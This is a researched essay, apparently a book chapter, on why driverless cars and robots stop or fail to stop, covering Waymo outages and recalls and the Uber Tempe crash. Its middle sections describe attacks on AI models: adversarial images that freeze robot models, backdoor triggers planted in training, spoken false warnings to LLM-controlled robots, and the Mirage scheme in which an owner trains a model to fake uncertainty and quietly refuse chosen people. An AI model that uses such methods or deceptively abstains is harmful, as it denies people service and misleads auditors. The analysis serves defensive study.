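A designer who tunes a car's threshold for requesting help by looking at one car at a time assumes that each car's requests are independent of the others'. Under that assumption, the staff in the example would seem far larger than necessary, because with an average of 4 requests a minute, a minute with more than 20 would occur about once in 1,000 years. But a power cut makes hundreds of cars uncertain about the same thing at once, and a flood or a large crowd can do the same.

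Single-car tests also underestimate the delay that a question causes. On a normal day in the example, a question might take a minute of the car's time. During the power cut, it takes 35 minutes. The staff answer one request every 3 seconds, so each new request adds 3 seconds to the wait of every request behind it until the queue clears. If that takes two hours, 2,400 later requests each wait 3 seconds longer, adding another 120 minutes in total. A car that counted only its own wait would leave out most of the delay caused by its question.

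### Telling the cars about the outage

Waymo's main remedy was to send its cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". The company can now mark an area as blacked out, and a sudden rise in requests about dead signals triggers an internal alert.

This can reduce the number of questions without making the cars less careful. Suppose that on an ordinary day one signal in 1,000 is out, and that a car's cameras miss a working signal one time in 2,000. A car that sees no light should then be only about 67% sure that the signal is out. If it knows that 90% of the signals in the area are out, it should be more than 99.99% sure. The threshold for asking stays the same, but far fewer cars fall below it.

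The information can confirm whether a signal is dead, but the car still has to judge whether the junction is clear. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) quotes a passenger whose car stopped at a busy junction with dark signals, a minute from his home. He thought the car did not know what to do because so many people were crossing. Marking the area as blacked out would not have helped the car predict when those people would let it through.

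Lowering the confidence a car needs before it crosses would also reduce the number of questions, but the cars would make more mistakes. Waymo describes only the better information. To show that its cars were not simply crossing with less confidence, it would need to publish how often they cross wrongly before and after the change. Neither of its accounts gives an error rate for the 7,000 crossings.

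### Other ways to shorten the queue

In the example, hiring enough staff to double capacity to 40 requests a minute would still leave each car waiting 15 minutes. Removing the queue would take enough staff to handle 160 requests a minute, eight times the original capacity, and on a normal day they would be busy 2.5% of the time. A company could instead train employees with other jobs to step in, but they would have to start within minutes.

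Cars could also share answers. If the outage covers 100 junctions and a worker's answer about each one stays valid for 10 minutes, the staff need to give only 10 answers a minute, however many cars pass through. This works for "the signal is out" but not for "the way is clear", which may be false a few seconds later. Sharing also lets one mistake affect many cars. If 800 workers each decide for one car, with a 0.1% chance of error, there will probably be one error or none. If one worker decides for all 800 cars, there is a 99.9% chance of no errors and a 0.1% chance of 800. That risk may be acceptable for a dead traffic light, but a wrong answer about the depth of water on a road could send the whole fleet into a flood.

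A priority queue leaves the average wait about the same but can let staff handle the most harmful delays first. If 35 of the 700 waiting cars are blocking an ambulance, a fire engine or a bus, the staff can answer all 35 in under two minutes. SFCTA reports that Waymo has since introduced a form of triage. The emergency hotline still needs enough staff of its own, because Waymo has to find out which cars are most urgent, and in December the people who knew were waiting on hold.

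The order in which staff answer requests also matters when the cars block one another. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith points out that pictures of the outage show robotaxis stuck behind other robotaxis. Answering the second car in a line achieves nothing until the first one moves. Smith suggests that a company will find this hard to manage if it treats each car as independent, and that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone.

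### A price that rises with the queue

The company can instead make cars assign a higher penalty to asking as the queue grows. Suppose that a wrong crossing is as bad as a car standing in a lane for 10,000 minutes, and that asking removes the risk. On a normal day, when the penalty is 1 minute, a car should ask if the chance of a mistake is above 0.01%. During the power cut, the penalty is 155 minutes (35 of the car's own delay plus 120 of delay to others), so it should ask only if the chance is above 1.55%.

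An outage fills the junctions with pedestrians who have no signals, and if the mistake might be hitting one of them, 10,000 minutes, or about a week, is much too low a figure for the harm. But a long queue can also be a reason to decline by getting out of the lane instead of stopping in it. If pulling over or turning into a side street counts as a loss of 20 minutes, the car should cross when the risk is below 0.2% and leave the junction when the risk is higher. On these figures, stopping in the lane to ask is never the best choice.

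This doesn't work for a car that has nowhere to go, such as one already boxed in by traffic. If all the cars receive the same penalty, they may also stop asking at the same time, then all start again when the queue clears. Updating the penalty gradually, or at different times for different cars, would reduce these swings.

Extra staff cannot help a car that has lost its link, and the other remedies also need to account for link failure. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco outage also knocked out cellular networks. Waymo blames the backlog for the delays and does not mention lost connections. Whether the cause is a backlog or a lost connection, a car that would otherwise wait indefinitely for a reply needs a time limit, after which it uses a fallback that does not depend on the radio link.

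### Cars held by traffic

Faster answers help only if a car has stopped because it is unsure what to do. Waymo says its 1,593 stops include cars held up by congestion, other drivers' erratic behaviour and stationary vehicles in front of them. The total therefore doesn't show how many stops came from the cars' own caution. The causes can also overlap, since a robotaxi stuck in traffic may be behind another robotaxi that is waiting for an answer. A record of when each car sent its request, when it got a reply and whether the road ahead was clear would separate most of the cases.

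Heavy traffic seems to have been the main reason Waymo cars caused jams in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 people came to the waterfront for fireworks, and that as they left, Waymo cars blocked junctions and held some people up for over three hours. KQED reports that more than 30 of the cars got stuck in the only parking area for the show. Waymo told reporters that extreme congestion had disrupted its operations and that some cars had run out of battery while idling (NBC Palm Springs, 2026). Tow trucks had to remove some of them.

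A car with a flat battery still blocks the road after the traffic clears. If a standing car uses 2 kilowatts for its computers, sensors and air conditioning, it can wait two hours with 4 kilowatt-hours left. Keeping cars with low batteries away from the event would have helped, as would sending them home before the crowd left, much as a drone has to turn back while it can still reach home. A lower threshold for crossing junctions would not have freed a car surrounded by other vehicles.

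### Cars held by water

A clearer case of caution came during the flooding of 18 November 2026, when a Waymo car on Oak Street stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Other drivers steered into deeper water to get around it, according to a *San Francisco Chronicle* report quoted in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). The lane was passable, so the water did not physically hold the car. The cause is less clear for another car, which The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* lists as disabled at a different junction.

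Caution about water is reasonable, and NBC Palm Springs mentions a Waymo car that drove into floodwater in Atlanta earlier in the year. But the car on Oak Street stopped where it forced other drivers into deeper water. Stopping before the flooded stretch, or at the kerb, would have kept it out of the water without putting them at risk.

A trip can fail even if the car pulls over safely each time. Barmann reports that one passenger spent an hour and a half in a car that pulled over about ten times, and could no longer reach support. Another passenger told the *Chronicle* that three specialists took half an hour to move her car to the right-hand lane. Smith had suggested after the power cut that a car might reject everything its remote assistants propose, a problem that more staff would not fix.

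Such cases also take much more staff time than dark signals do. Suppose the 20 answers a minute in the example come from 20 people who each take one minute per answer. In an hour, they can confirm 1,200 dark signals, but if each stuck car takes one person half an hour, they can free only 40 cars. A staffing plan based on the number of requests would not account for this difference.

### Taking the fleet off the road

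Waymo paused its service at about 11 a.m. that day, roughly 40 minutes after the scene on Oak Street. The Machine Record notes that the company had tracked the storm and had already reduced its fleet. Waymo acted earlier for the next storms, pausing its Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on 23 November because of the forecast, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

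Withdrawing the cars in advance removes the queue and the obstructions, but it also cancels every ride, including those on dry streets. Withdrawing only some of them can be enough if the company knows how many its staff can support, which is 100 in the power-cut example. Withdrawal is harder once the trouble has started, because cars returning to the depot have to cross the same dark junctions. In December, Waymo began recalling cars at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power, and hundreds were still out when the requests surged.

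Koopman argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after a mishandled blackout, regulators should demand proof that a company can handle an earthquake, which comes without warning. SFMTA wants the state to require emergency plans that match the size of each fleet, and joint exercises with the city to test them. For an adequate exercise, a company with 800 cars would need to simulate all of them at once, rather than send one car 800 times through a junction with its traffic lights out. The simulation should use the company's actual number of staff, with part of the phone network down, and measure how long an ambulance has to wait.

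## How can someone turn a robot's caution to their own ends?

The San Francisco power cut stopped driverless cars by accident, but people can also stop robots deliberately. An availability attack aims to make a system stop working rather than make errors. Protesters, thieves and rival companies may all gain when a robot stops needlessly. A robot's owner can also gain, by refusing to serve someone and claiming that the robot was uncertain.

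### Traffic cones and parked bicycles

In the summer of 2023, an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars in San Francisco to try to stop Waymo and Cruise from expanding. According to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, a car with a cone on it flashed its lights and stayed put until someone removed the cone. The group did this dozens of times. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reports that it also posted a TikTok video showing others how to do it.

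A reporter from Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, watched the group stop three cars on 8 July. On its busiest night that week, the group stopped about ten. Members said company staff could arrive within ten minutes to free a car. Ten such stops add up to less than two hours of lost driving, so the cones did little damage to fleets with hundreds of cars. But protesters could stop a car in a few seconds, and the company then had to send a crew to free it.

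Waymo called the protest vandalism and said that the group misunderstood how its cars work. Neither company told KQED why a cone disables a car. Stopping is defensible, though, because a car can't easily distinguish a protester's cone from a police officer's. San Francisco's police and fire departments had counted 55 incidents in six months of driverless cars getting in the way of rescue work, some because the cars wouldn't move. A city that wants emergency crews to be able to control these cars has to accept some risk that other people will control them too.

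Harmless objects can make a self-driving car stop without touching it. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) tested three planners from two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware, and found nine flaws of this kind. In one simulation, a car waited forever at an empty junction because the planner counted bicycles parked off the road as traffic waiting its turn. Eight of the flaws came from overcautious settings or rules, and the ninth was probably a programming error. The team also had a person drive a real car past a cardboard box and a bin, then fed the sensor recordings to Autoware, which returned a decision to stop in every frame. The software never controlled the car.

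Wan and colleagues warn that narrowing the safety margins could cause crashes. They suggest margins that shrink as the car slows down. A car moving at 1.5 metres per second can stop within 30 centimetres of starting to brake at 4 metres per second squared, so it could safely pass objects that would be too close at normal speed. They did not build or test such a system.

### Images that make a robot freeze

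Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FreezeVLA*, attacked vision-language-action models by altering camera images so that a model would do nothing, whatever instruction it received. They changed each colour value by at most 4 steps on a 255-step scale. Across four sets of simulated tasks, the altered images froze the OpenVLA model in 95.4% of cases, SpatialVLA in 73.3% and π0 in 59.8%, an average of 76.2%. Random noise of the same strength froze OpenVLA in 8.3% of cases and never froze the other two, so poor image quality doesn't explain the result.

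The attacker must know the model's internal parameters and be able to change the images it receives. The parameters are easy to get for these three models, which are open-source, but harder to get for a company's private model. To change the images, an attacker would have to tamper with the camera feed or reproduce the alteration with a physical object. Wang and colleagues tested the attack only in simulation, so their results don't show whether the effect would survive changing light and a moving camera, or how long a physical robot would stay frozen.

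*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) tested a printed patch on a real robot arm. With the patch in the camera's view, OpenVLA's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. The arm mishandled objects and failed to finish its tasks, but it did not freeze. Nobody has yet shown that a printed image can freeze a physical robot the way FreezeVLA does in simulation.

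Changing the robot's confidence threshold would probably not help against FreezeVLA, because the attack raises the probability of the output that means "do nothing" or "finished", so the model may be highly confident when it freezes. Wang and colleagues point out that a frozen robot looks like one on standby, which could delay anyone coming to help. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, distinguishes FreezeVLA from attacks that slow a model down by making it compute more, so a monitor that watches for an overloaded processor may also miss it.

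### Triggers hidden in training

Attacks on systems that abstain are older than VLAs. In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) studied image classifiers paired with a certifier, a program that tries to prove that no small change to an image would change the classifier's answer. If the proof fails, the classifier abstains and a fallback takes over. The attacker plants a hidden trigger during training so that the proof fails on most images that contain it.

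In a test on German traffic signs, the certifier approved 83% of answers from the best-protected classifier. After the researchers added 1% of poisoned examples to the training data, the abstention rate on images with the trigger rose from 17% to 59%, so a person who handled every abstention would have 3.5 times as much work. The certifier still approved 82% of answers on images without the trigger, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. In a test on handwritten digits where the attacker controlled the whole training process, the approval rate on images with the trigger fell by as much as 95 percentage points, although the classifier still got 98.6% of them right.

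Three existing defences did little against the attack. One removed inactive parts of the network, which raised the approval rate on triggered digits from 16% to 38%, still far below the 91% on ordinary ones. The other two try to detect hidden triggers, and they found nothing because this trigger doesn't push the classifier towards any particular wrong answer.

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that a fallback must be able to handle the full load, not just the occasional hard case. In the power-cut example, the remote staff had spare capacity until all the cars asked for help at once. Power cuts happen at random, but someone with a hidden trigger could choose the worst moment to use it.

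*!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026) applies a similar attack to a robot arm that moves Lego bricks. A few poisoned demonstrations teach the model to respond to a trigger word. The arm works normally until the word appears in an instruction, then moves to a fixed position instead of doing the task. The risk is greatest for teams that train on demonstrations shared by strangers.

### Jamming a drone into its fallback

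A drone that loses its radio link usually hovers, lands or flies home, so anyone who can break the link has some control over where it goes. Makers of counter-drone jammers advertise this effect, since a drone that flies home may lead the police to its pilot. sUAS News' *Civil Aviation Authority issues guidance as counter-drone technology disrupts UK airspace* (2026) reports a "dramatic increase" in jamming by military and law enforcement agencies. A delivery drone could therefore lose its link because the police were jamming a different drone, although the reported increase is in jamming, not in forced landings.

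The best-known case of a forced fallback is disputed. In December 2011, Iran displayed a captured American surveillance drone, an RQ-170. An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that Iran had jammed the drone's link, which switched it to autopilot, and had then sent it false position signals that made it land in Iran as it tried to return to its home base. American officials blamed a malfunction, and the public evidence doesn't show which account is right.

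Interference with positioning can do more harm than a lost radio link, because a drone that can't determine its position can't fly home. In October 2018, 46 drones fell during a light show over Hong Kong's harbour, and the city's tourism board blamed interference with their satellite positioning.

What an attacker gains depends on the robot's fallback. If a delivery drone lands wherever it loses its link, a thief with a jammer gets the parcel. If it flies home, the thief gets nothing, but a vandal could still block deliveries to a whole street. A drone that finishes its approved route without the link thwarts both, but its operator can't call it back if the landing pad is occupied.

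### Owners who fake uncertainty

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model's owner could abuse abstention. In its example, a lender wants to avoid certain applicants, but rejecting them openly could attract regulators' attention. The lender instead labels them "uncertain" and sends them through a slow and demanding review.

The researchers built an attack of this kind, called Mirage. The owner trains the model normally on most cases. For the people it wants to avoid, it trains the model to spread its probability almost evenly over the possible answers, with a small bonus for the right one. If there are C possible answers and the bonus is ε, the target probability for the right answer is

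ε + (1 − ε)/C

If there are two possible answers and the right one gets a bonus of 0.2, the model assigns 60% confidence to the right answer and 40% to the wrong one. The model still chooses correctly, but a system that requires 90% confidence abstains every time.

In a test on loans, the attack targeted applicants under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted to borrow for home improvements. The model's accuracy was 91.7% before the attack and 91.8% after. Among the targeted applicants, it was 93.6% before and 93.7% after, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

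A taxi company could try the same trick on a district it finds unprofitable. Its cars would report low confidence there and decline trips, and the refusals would look like a safety measure. A drone delivery company could do this to customers who live a long flight away. Rabanser also extends Mirage to models that output a continuous quantity, which resembles steering a car more than approving a loan does. However, the experiments used loan and income records, photographs and artificial data, not robots. A driverless car combines several models with a planner, so its owner would have to lower whichever confidence score determines whether the car goes.

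The owner can also cheat more simply if the system stores the penalty for a mistake separately from its probability estimates. Raising that penalty in one district makes the cars decline more trips there, without altering any confidence score.

### Checking whether the uncertainty is real

Confidential Guardian, the defence that Rabanser and colleagues propose, tests a model's calibration to find answers that are right more often than the model's confidence suggests. An auditor supplies cases with known answers, and the company runs its model on them. The company then produces a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The auditor can then confirm, without seeing the model, that the scores came from the one the company had committed to, and that the gap between confidence and accuracy stays below an agreed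 limit at every confidence level.

Mirage left a clear trace in these tests. On the loans, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points, and it reached 11 points at the confidence level the attack targeted. On a set of everyday images, where the attack targeted pictures of willow trees, the gap at the targeted confidence level was 58 points.

The check works only if the auditor's data include enough of the affected cases. Suppose a taxi company's model gives 60% confidence to 50 scenes that are truly hard, and gets 30 right. It also gives 60% to 50 scenes from the unwanted district, where the uncertainty is fake, and gets 47 right. The model is then right on 77 of the 100 scenes, which is suspicious because its accuracy is 17 points above its stated confidence. If the auditor has only five scenes from that district and the model gets them all right,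 its accuracy is 35 out of 55, or 64%, and a gap of 4 points could easily be chance.

An auditor therefore needs recordings from the district itself, made at the hours when cars decline trips there. If the company chooses the data, it can leave those streets out. People can label a recording to show whether the road was clear, but someone may have to make the whole trip to find out whether it would have gone well.

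The proof is much slower for large models than for small ones. On a laptop, it took 0.42 seconds per loan application, but an estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per photograph of a face. A thousand photographs would take almost four days. OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters, compared with about 25 million in the face model, so auditing a VLA this way would need far more computing power, a smaller set of test cases or a faster kind of proof.

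Models often become badly calibrated by accident, so a failed check doesn't prove dishonesty. A company could also pass the check and use a simpler trick, changing the assumed costs, but test orders could reveal the effect. If an auditor places 200 orders in each of two districts and the company declines 10 in the first and 30 in the second, the difference is 10 percentage points, give or take 6. The second district may have harder streets, so the auditor would also need to inspect the thresholds and costs the company uses there.

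### Why lowering the threshold can backfire

An operator whose robots keep stopping for pranksters may want the robots to act at a lower confidence. This makes them harder to stop, but they also act in more of the cases where the danger is real.

Suppose the delivery drone makes 100 deliveries where it is 80% confident that the landing pad is clear and can't get a second look. In 50 of them the uncertainty is genuine, and 10 of those pads are occupied. In the other 50, a prankster has left a coat on an otherwise empty pad. With the costs used earlier, 8 for flying home and 100 for landing on an occupied pad, the drone should land only when it is more than 92% confident. It therefore flies home all 100 times, which costs 800 in total. If the operator lowers the threshold to 75%, the drone lands every time, and the 10 occupied pads cost 1,000.

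If the prankster leaves 100 coats instead of 50, flying home costs 1,200 in total while landing still costs 1,000. Landing is now the better choice under the formula, although the 10 occupied pads are as dangerous as before. If hitting a person costs 1,000 instead of 100, the prankster would need more than 1,200 coats to make landing the better choice. A realistic cost for injuries therefore makes the drone much harder to manipulate.

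Recalibration can also make the drone land on pads with lower scores, even if nobody changes the threshold. With 100 coats, 140 of the 150 pads it scores at 80% are clear, which is 93%. If the operator recalibrates the drone using these records, it will treat a score of 80% as 93% and start landing on those pads. The operator should keep suspected pranks out of the calibration data and look for a way to tell a coat from a person before changing the threshold.

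### Testing the defences

The most direct evidence on defences comes from Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*. They simulated the decisions of a home robot that receives camera images and a transcript of nearby speech. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model and only has to get a short, false safety warning into the transcript, for example by playing it through a loudspeaker. The researchers tested four vision-language models with six defensive instructions. The table averages the results over the four models for the five most effective warnings. "Any disruption" also counts false alerts to people and pauses to acknowledge the warning.

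| Instruction to the robot | Full stops | Any disruption |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 68% | 72% |
| Obey only registered voices | 58% | 70% |
| Check the warning against the camera | 31% | 50% |
| Be cautious and alert someone, but don't stop | 24% | 53% |
| Reason through four checks first | 22% | 42% |
| Ignore warnings from the microphone | 12% | 41% |
| Wait for three warnings within five seconds | 9% | 41% |

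The defences prevented more full stops than other disruptions. Much of the remaining disruption came from one model, Qwen3-VL, which often paused even when there was no attack. Ignoring the microphone cut the models' response to genuine hazards to below 7%, so it is a worse defence than it looks in the table.

Checking a second sensor halved the number of full stops on average, but made one model stop more often, in 71% of cases instead of 45%. A second sensor also helps only if it can detect the reported hazard. Across all the tests, a false report of an overheating motor stopped the robot 10.9% of the time and a false report of spilled liquid 2.4%, probably because the camera could show a dry floor but not the motor's temperature. A temperature sensor could expose the false report about the motor, though Steinberg and Gal did not test one. Requiring two sensors to agree also makes the robot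 miss more real hazards. If each sensor independently detects 95% of them, both detect only about 90%, so the robot misses about twice as many as it would with one sensor.

Waiting for three warnings prevented the most full stops, but a bystander may shout only once, and a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 5 metres in five seconds. One loudspeaker can also play several warnings. Two different false warnings stopped the robots in about 83% of trials, while the same warning given twice stopped them in 57%. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of an emergency.

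A cap on the number of stops per hour has a similar weakness, because an attacker can use up the allowed stops before a real emergency. If ignoring a real warning is 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the robot should keep stopping until there are 1,000 false warnings for every real one. Someone should look for the loudspeaker playing the false warnings long before they become that common.

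Handling different inputs separately seems more promising. False warnings stopped the four models in 2.2% to 3.9% of trials when the operator's orders arrived as text and only other people's speech came through the microphone, compared with 4.9% to 14% when everything came through the microphone. These figures are lower than those in the table because they cover all the warnings and instructions tested. Telling a model to obey only registered voices helped little, because a transcript doesn't contain a voice to check.

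Steinberg and Gal recommend verifying the speaker before converting speech to text, and using safety hardware that doesn't depend on the language model, but they tested neither. Voice checks would exclude visitors and children, who may be the people in danger, so strangers would still need a way to stop the robot, such as a button on its body. A prankster could press the button too, but would have to walk up to each robot to do it.

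## How does the pressure to keep working wear caution down?

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it never made an emergency stop, partly because Uber had designed the software to avoid braking hard for false alarms.

### The last six seconds

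The table follows the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Speed | How the software classified her | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Kept going |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object, not moving | Kept going |
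| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Kept going |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle, not in the car's path | Kept going |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle, in the car's path | Recognized an emergency but held off braking |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle, in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

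The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Whenever it changed its classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Uber had not designed the software to expect people to cross outside marked crossings, although its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its drivers had occasionally encountered people doing so.

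Uber called the delay at 1.2 seconds "action suppression". If avoiding a crash required very hard or sudden braking, the software waited for one second, or until the human driver took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After that second, the car braked as hard as its settings allowed, but only if that would prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even though harder braking would have softened the impact. Braking for a possible hazard is a form of abstention, so this design reduced over-abstention but increased under-abstention.

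The one-second delay was only part of the problem, because the software could also increase the braking only gradually. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software recognized the emergency. Braking immediately within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35. After the crash, Uber let the braking build up four times as fast. With that change and the same maximum force, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

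The NTSB named the human driver's distraction as the probable cause. She was supposed to take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a video on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. The board listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. It accepted that briefly suppressing braking may be reasonable in a system that still makes many errors, but concluded that Uber had increased the danger by ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable.

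Uber had also removed two layers of protection. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. It also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, assuming perfect sensors. The built-in braking avoided a collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

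### Why complaints lower the threshold

Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable, and most operators of cautious robots share it. Needless stops are frequent and visible, and the operator pays for the delay, the refund or the tow truck. A stop that prevents an injury looks much the same, since the robot halts and nothing happens. An operator who adjusts the robot in response to complaints therefore sees many reasons to make it less cautious and almost none to make it more cautious.

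In an invented example, a fleet of driverless cars stops for possible hazards 1,000 times a month. Each stop counts as a loss of 1, an injury counts as a loss of 10,000, and 2% of stops lead to a complaint. The operator lowers the confidence a car needs before it drives on in three steps, each of which removes the stops that seem least necessary.

| Stops per month | Complaints per month | Added injuries per month | Chance of three months without an added injury | Total monthly cost |
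|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 1,000 |
| 500 | 10 | 0.02 | 94% | **700** |
| 250 | 5 | 0.1 | 74% | 1,250 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.3 | 41% | 3,100 |

The first step is an improvement, because the cars were stopping too often. The next two raise the total cost, even though complaints keep falling. If the operator tries each step for three months and keeps it unless someone is hurt, there is a 28% chance of reaching the last row without anyone being hurt. By then the total cost is more than four times what it was after the first step.

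Better records would not remove the whole incentive. If an operator bore only a tenth of the cost of an injury, and the victim or an insurer bore the rest, the operator would do best at 250 stops a month even if it knew every figure in the table. The bias can also enter earlier, if a designer uses complaints to set the penalty for abstaining in training.

### How people treat guards and alarms

Factory workers have long faced the same choice with machine guards, such as gates that stop a machine when someone opens them. In a survey on metalworking machines published in 2006 by the HVBG, then the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers, respondents estimated that people bypassed about 37% of protective devices, permanently or some of the time. Common reasons were to work faster and to do jobs the guard made awkward, such as setting up a machine or finding a fault. The figure is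 an estimate by people in the industry, not an inspectors' count, but it suggests that bypassing guards is common and not limited to a few reckless workers.

Drivers tolerate some safety systems more than others. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, checked cars that owners had brought to dealerships for servicing. In results published in 2018, it found front crash prevention switched on in 93% of the cars that had it, but lane-keeping systems switched on in only 51%. Much of the difference may be because lane systems tend to beep or tug at the wheel on ordinary trips, while emergency braking seldom activates.

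People who can't switch an alarm off may stop responding to it. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton, most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If a quarter of alarms are true, someone who responds at that rate without being able to tell which ones are true will miss three-quarters of the real emergencies.

False alarms don't always have this effect. In a 2009 study, Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined 495 warnings of possible mid-air conflicts at US air traffic control centres. Although 45% of the warnings were false, they found no evidence that controllers at centres with more false warnings ignored true ones or responded to them later. The controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the warning, perhaps because they could follow the traffic on their own screens. A remote assistant who looks at a robot's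 camera only after it asks a question has less information to check the question against.

Complaints about automatic braking show how visible false alarms are. In February 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation after 354 Tesla owners complained of needless braking over nine months. It had no reports of resulting crashes or injuries at that point. That month it also began investigating Honda cars after 278 complaints, six of them alleging collisions with minor injuries, so needless braking can hurt people too. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimates that automatic emergency braking halves the number of crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead. But drivers rarely know when they have avoided such a crash, so they don't write to the regulator about it.

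### School buses, floods and closed lanes

In some Waymo cars, a rule meant to keep traffic moving overrode a good reason to stop. The cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict other road users' behavior. According to Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights then drove on while the lights were still flashing, because the software determined that the cars were in the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It changed the software so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over staying stopped.

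That fix may not have been enough. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA has opened an inquiry into Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, and that most of the violations came after the company said it had installed the fix.

Software has more reason to keep a car moving on a fast road, where a stopped car may be hit from behind. Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an incident in April 2026, when an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross. The car slowed but kept going. Waymo did not explain in the filing why it didn't stop. The company's first remedy was to keep cars off fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding.

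Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six entries into closed freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026 and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between the cones. Waymo said the cars in the May entries may have failed to recognize the construction zone or wrongly given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. These faults need different remedies. Changing how much doubt makes a car stop won't help if the car doesn't recognize the closure, because it then registers no doubt about continuing. If it recognizes the closure but gives it too little weight, that weight needs correcting.

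Waymo took its cars off freeways, changed the software to address both faults and began to resume service on 25 June. Its cars began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three appear to involve the cars that entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

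In the same week, a Waymo car tried to get past a traffic break, in which police cars weave slowly across a freeway to hold traffic back. It briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but that a police car swerving ahead with its lights on was reason enough to slow down.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. A spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* called the cars' repeated entries into active construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. The ban was the second halt to its California freeway service that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo has to show that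 its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they can return (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, which Rivers reports cover 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the only remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns junctions where an officer directs traffic. It followed a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions and then briefly stopped detecting the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped, which suggests that the car moved off because it no longer detected the officer. If so, the fault resembles the one in Tempe, where the software also lost information it had already gathered about a person in the road. Waymo finished updating the cars for this second recall on 6 November, before filing it.

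No published source shows that any of these events happened because Waymo loosened its rules on asking for confirmation after the power cut of December 2025. Those rules concerned dark traffic signals on city streets, and the school-bus fault appeared three months before the power cut.

### What operators say in reply

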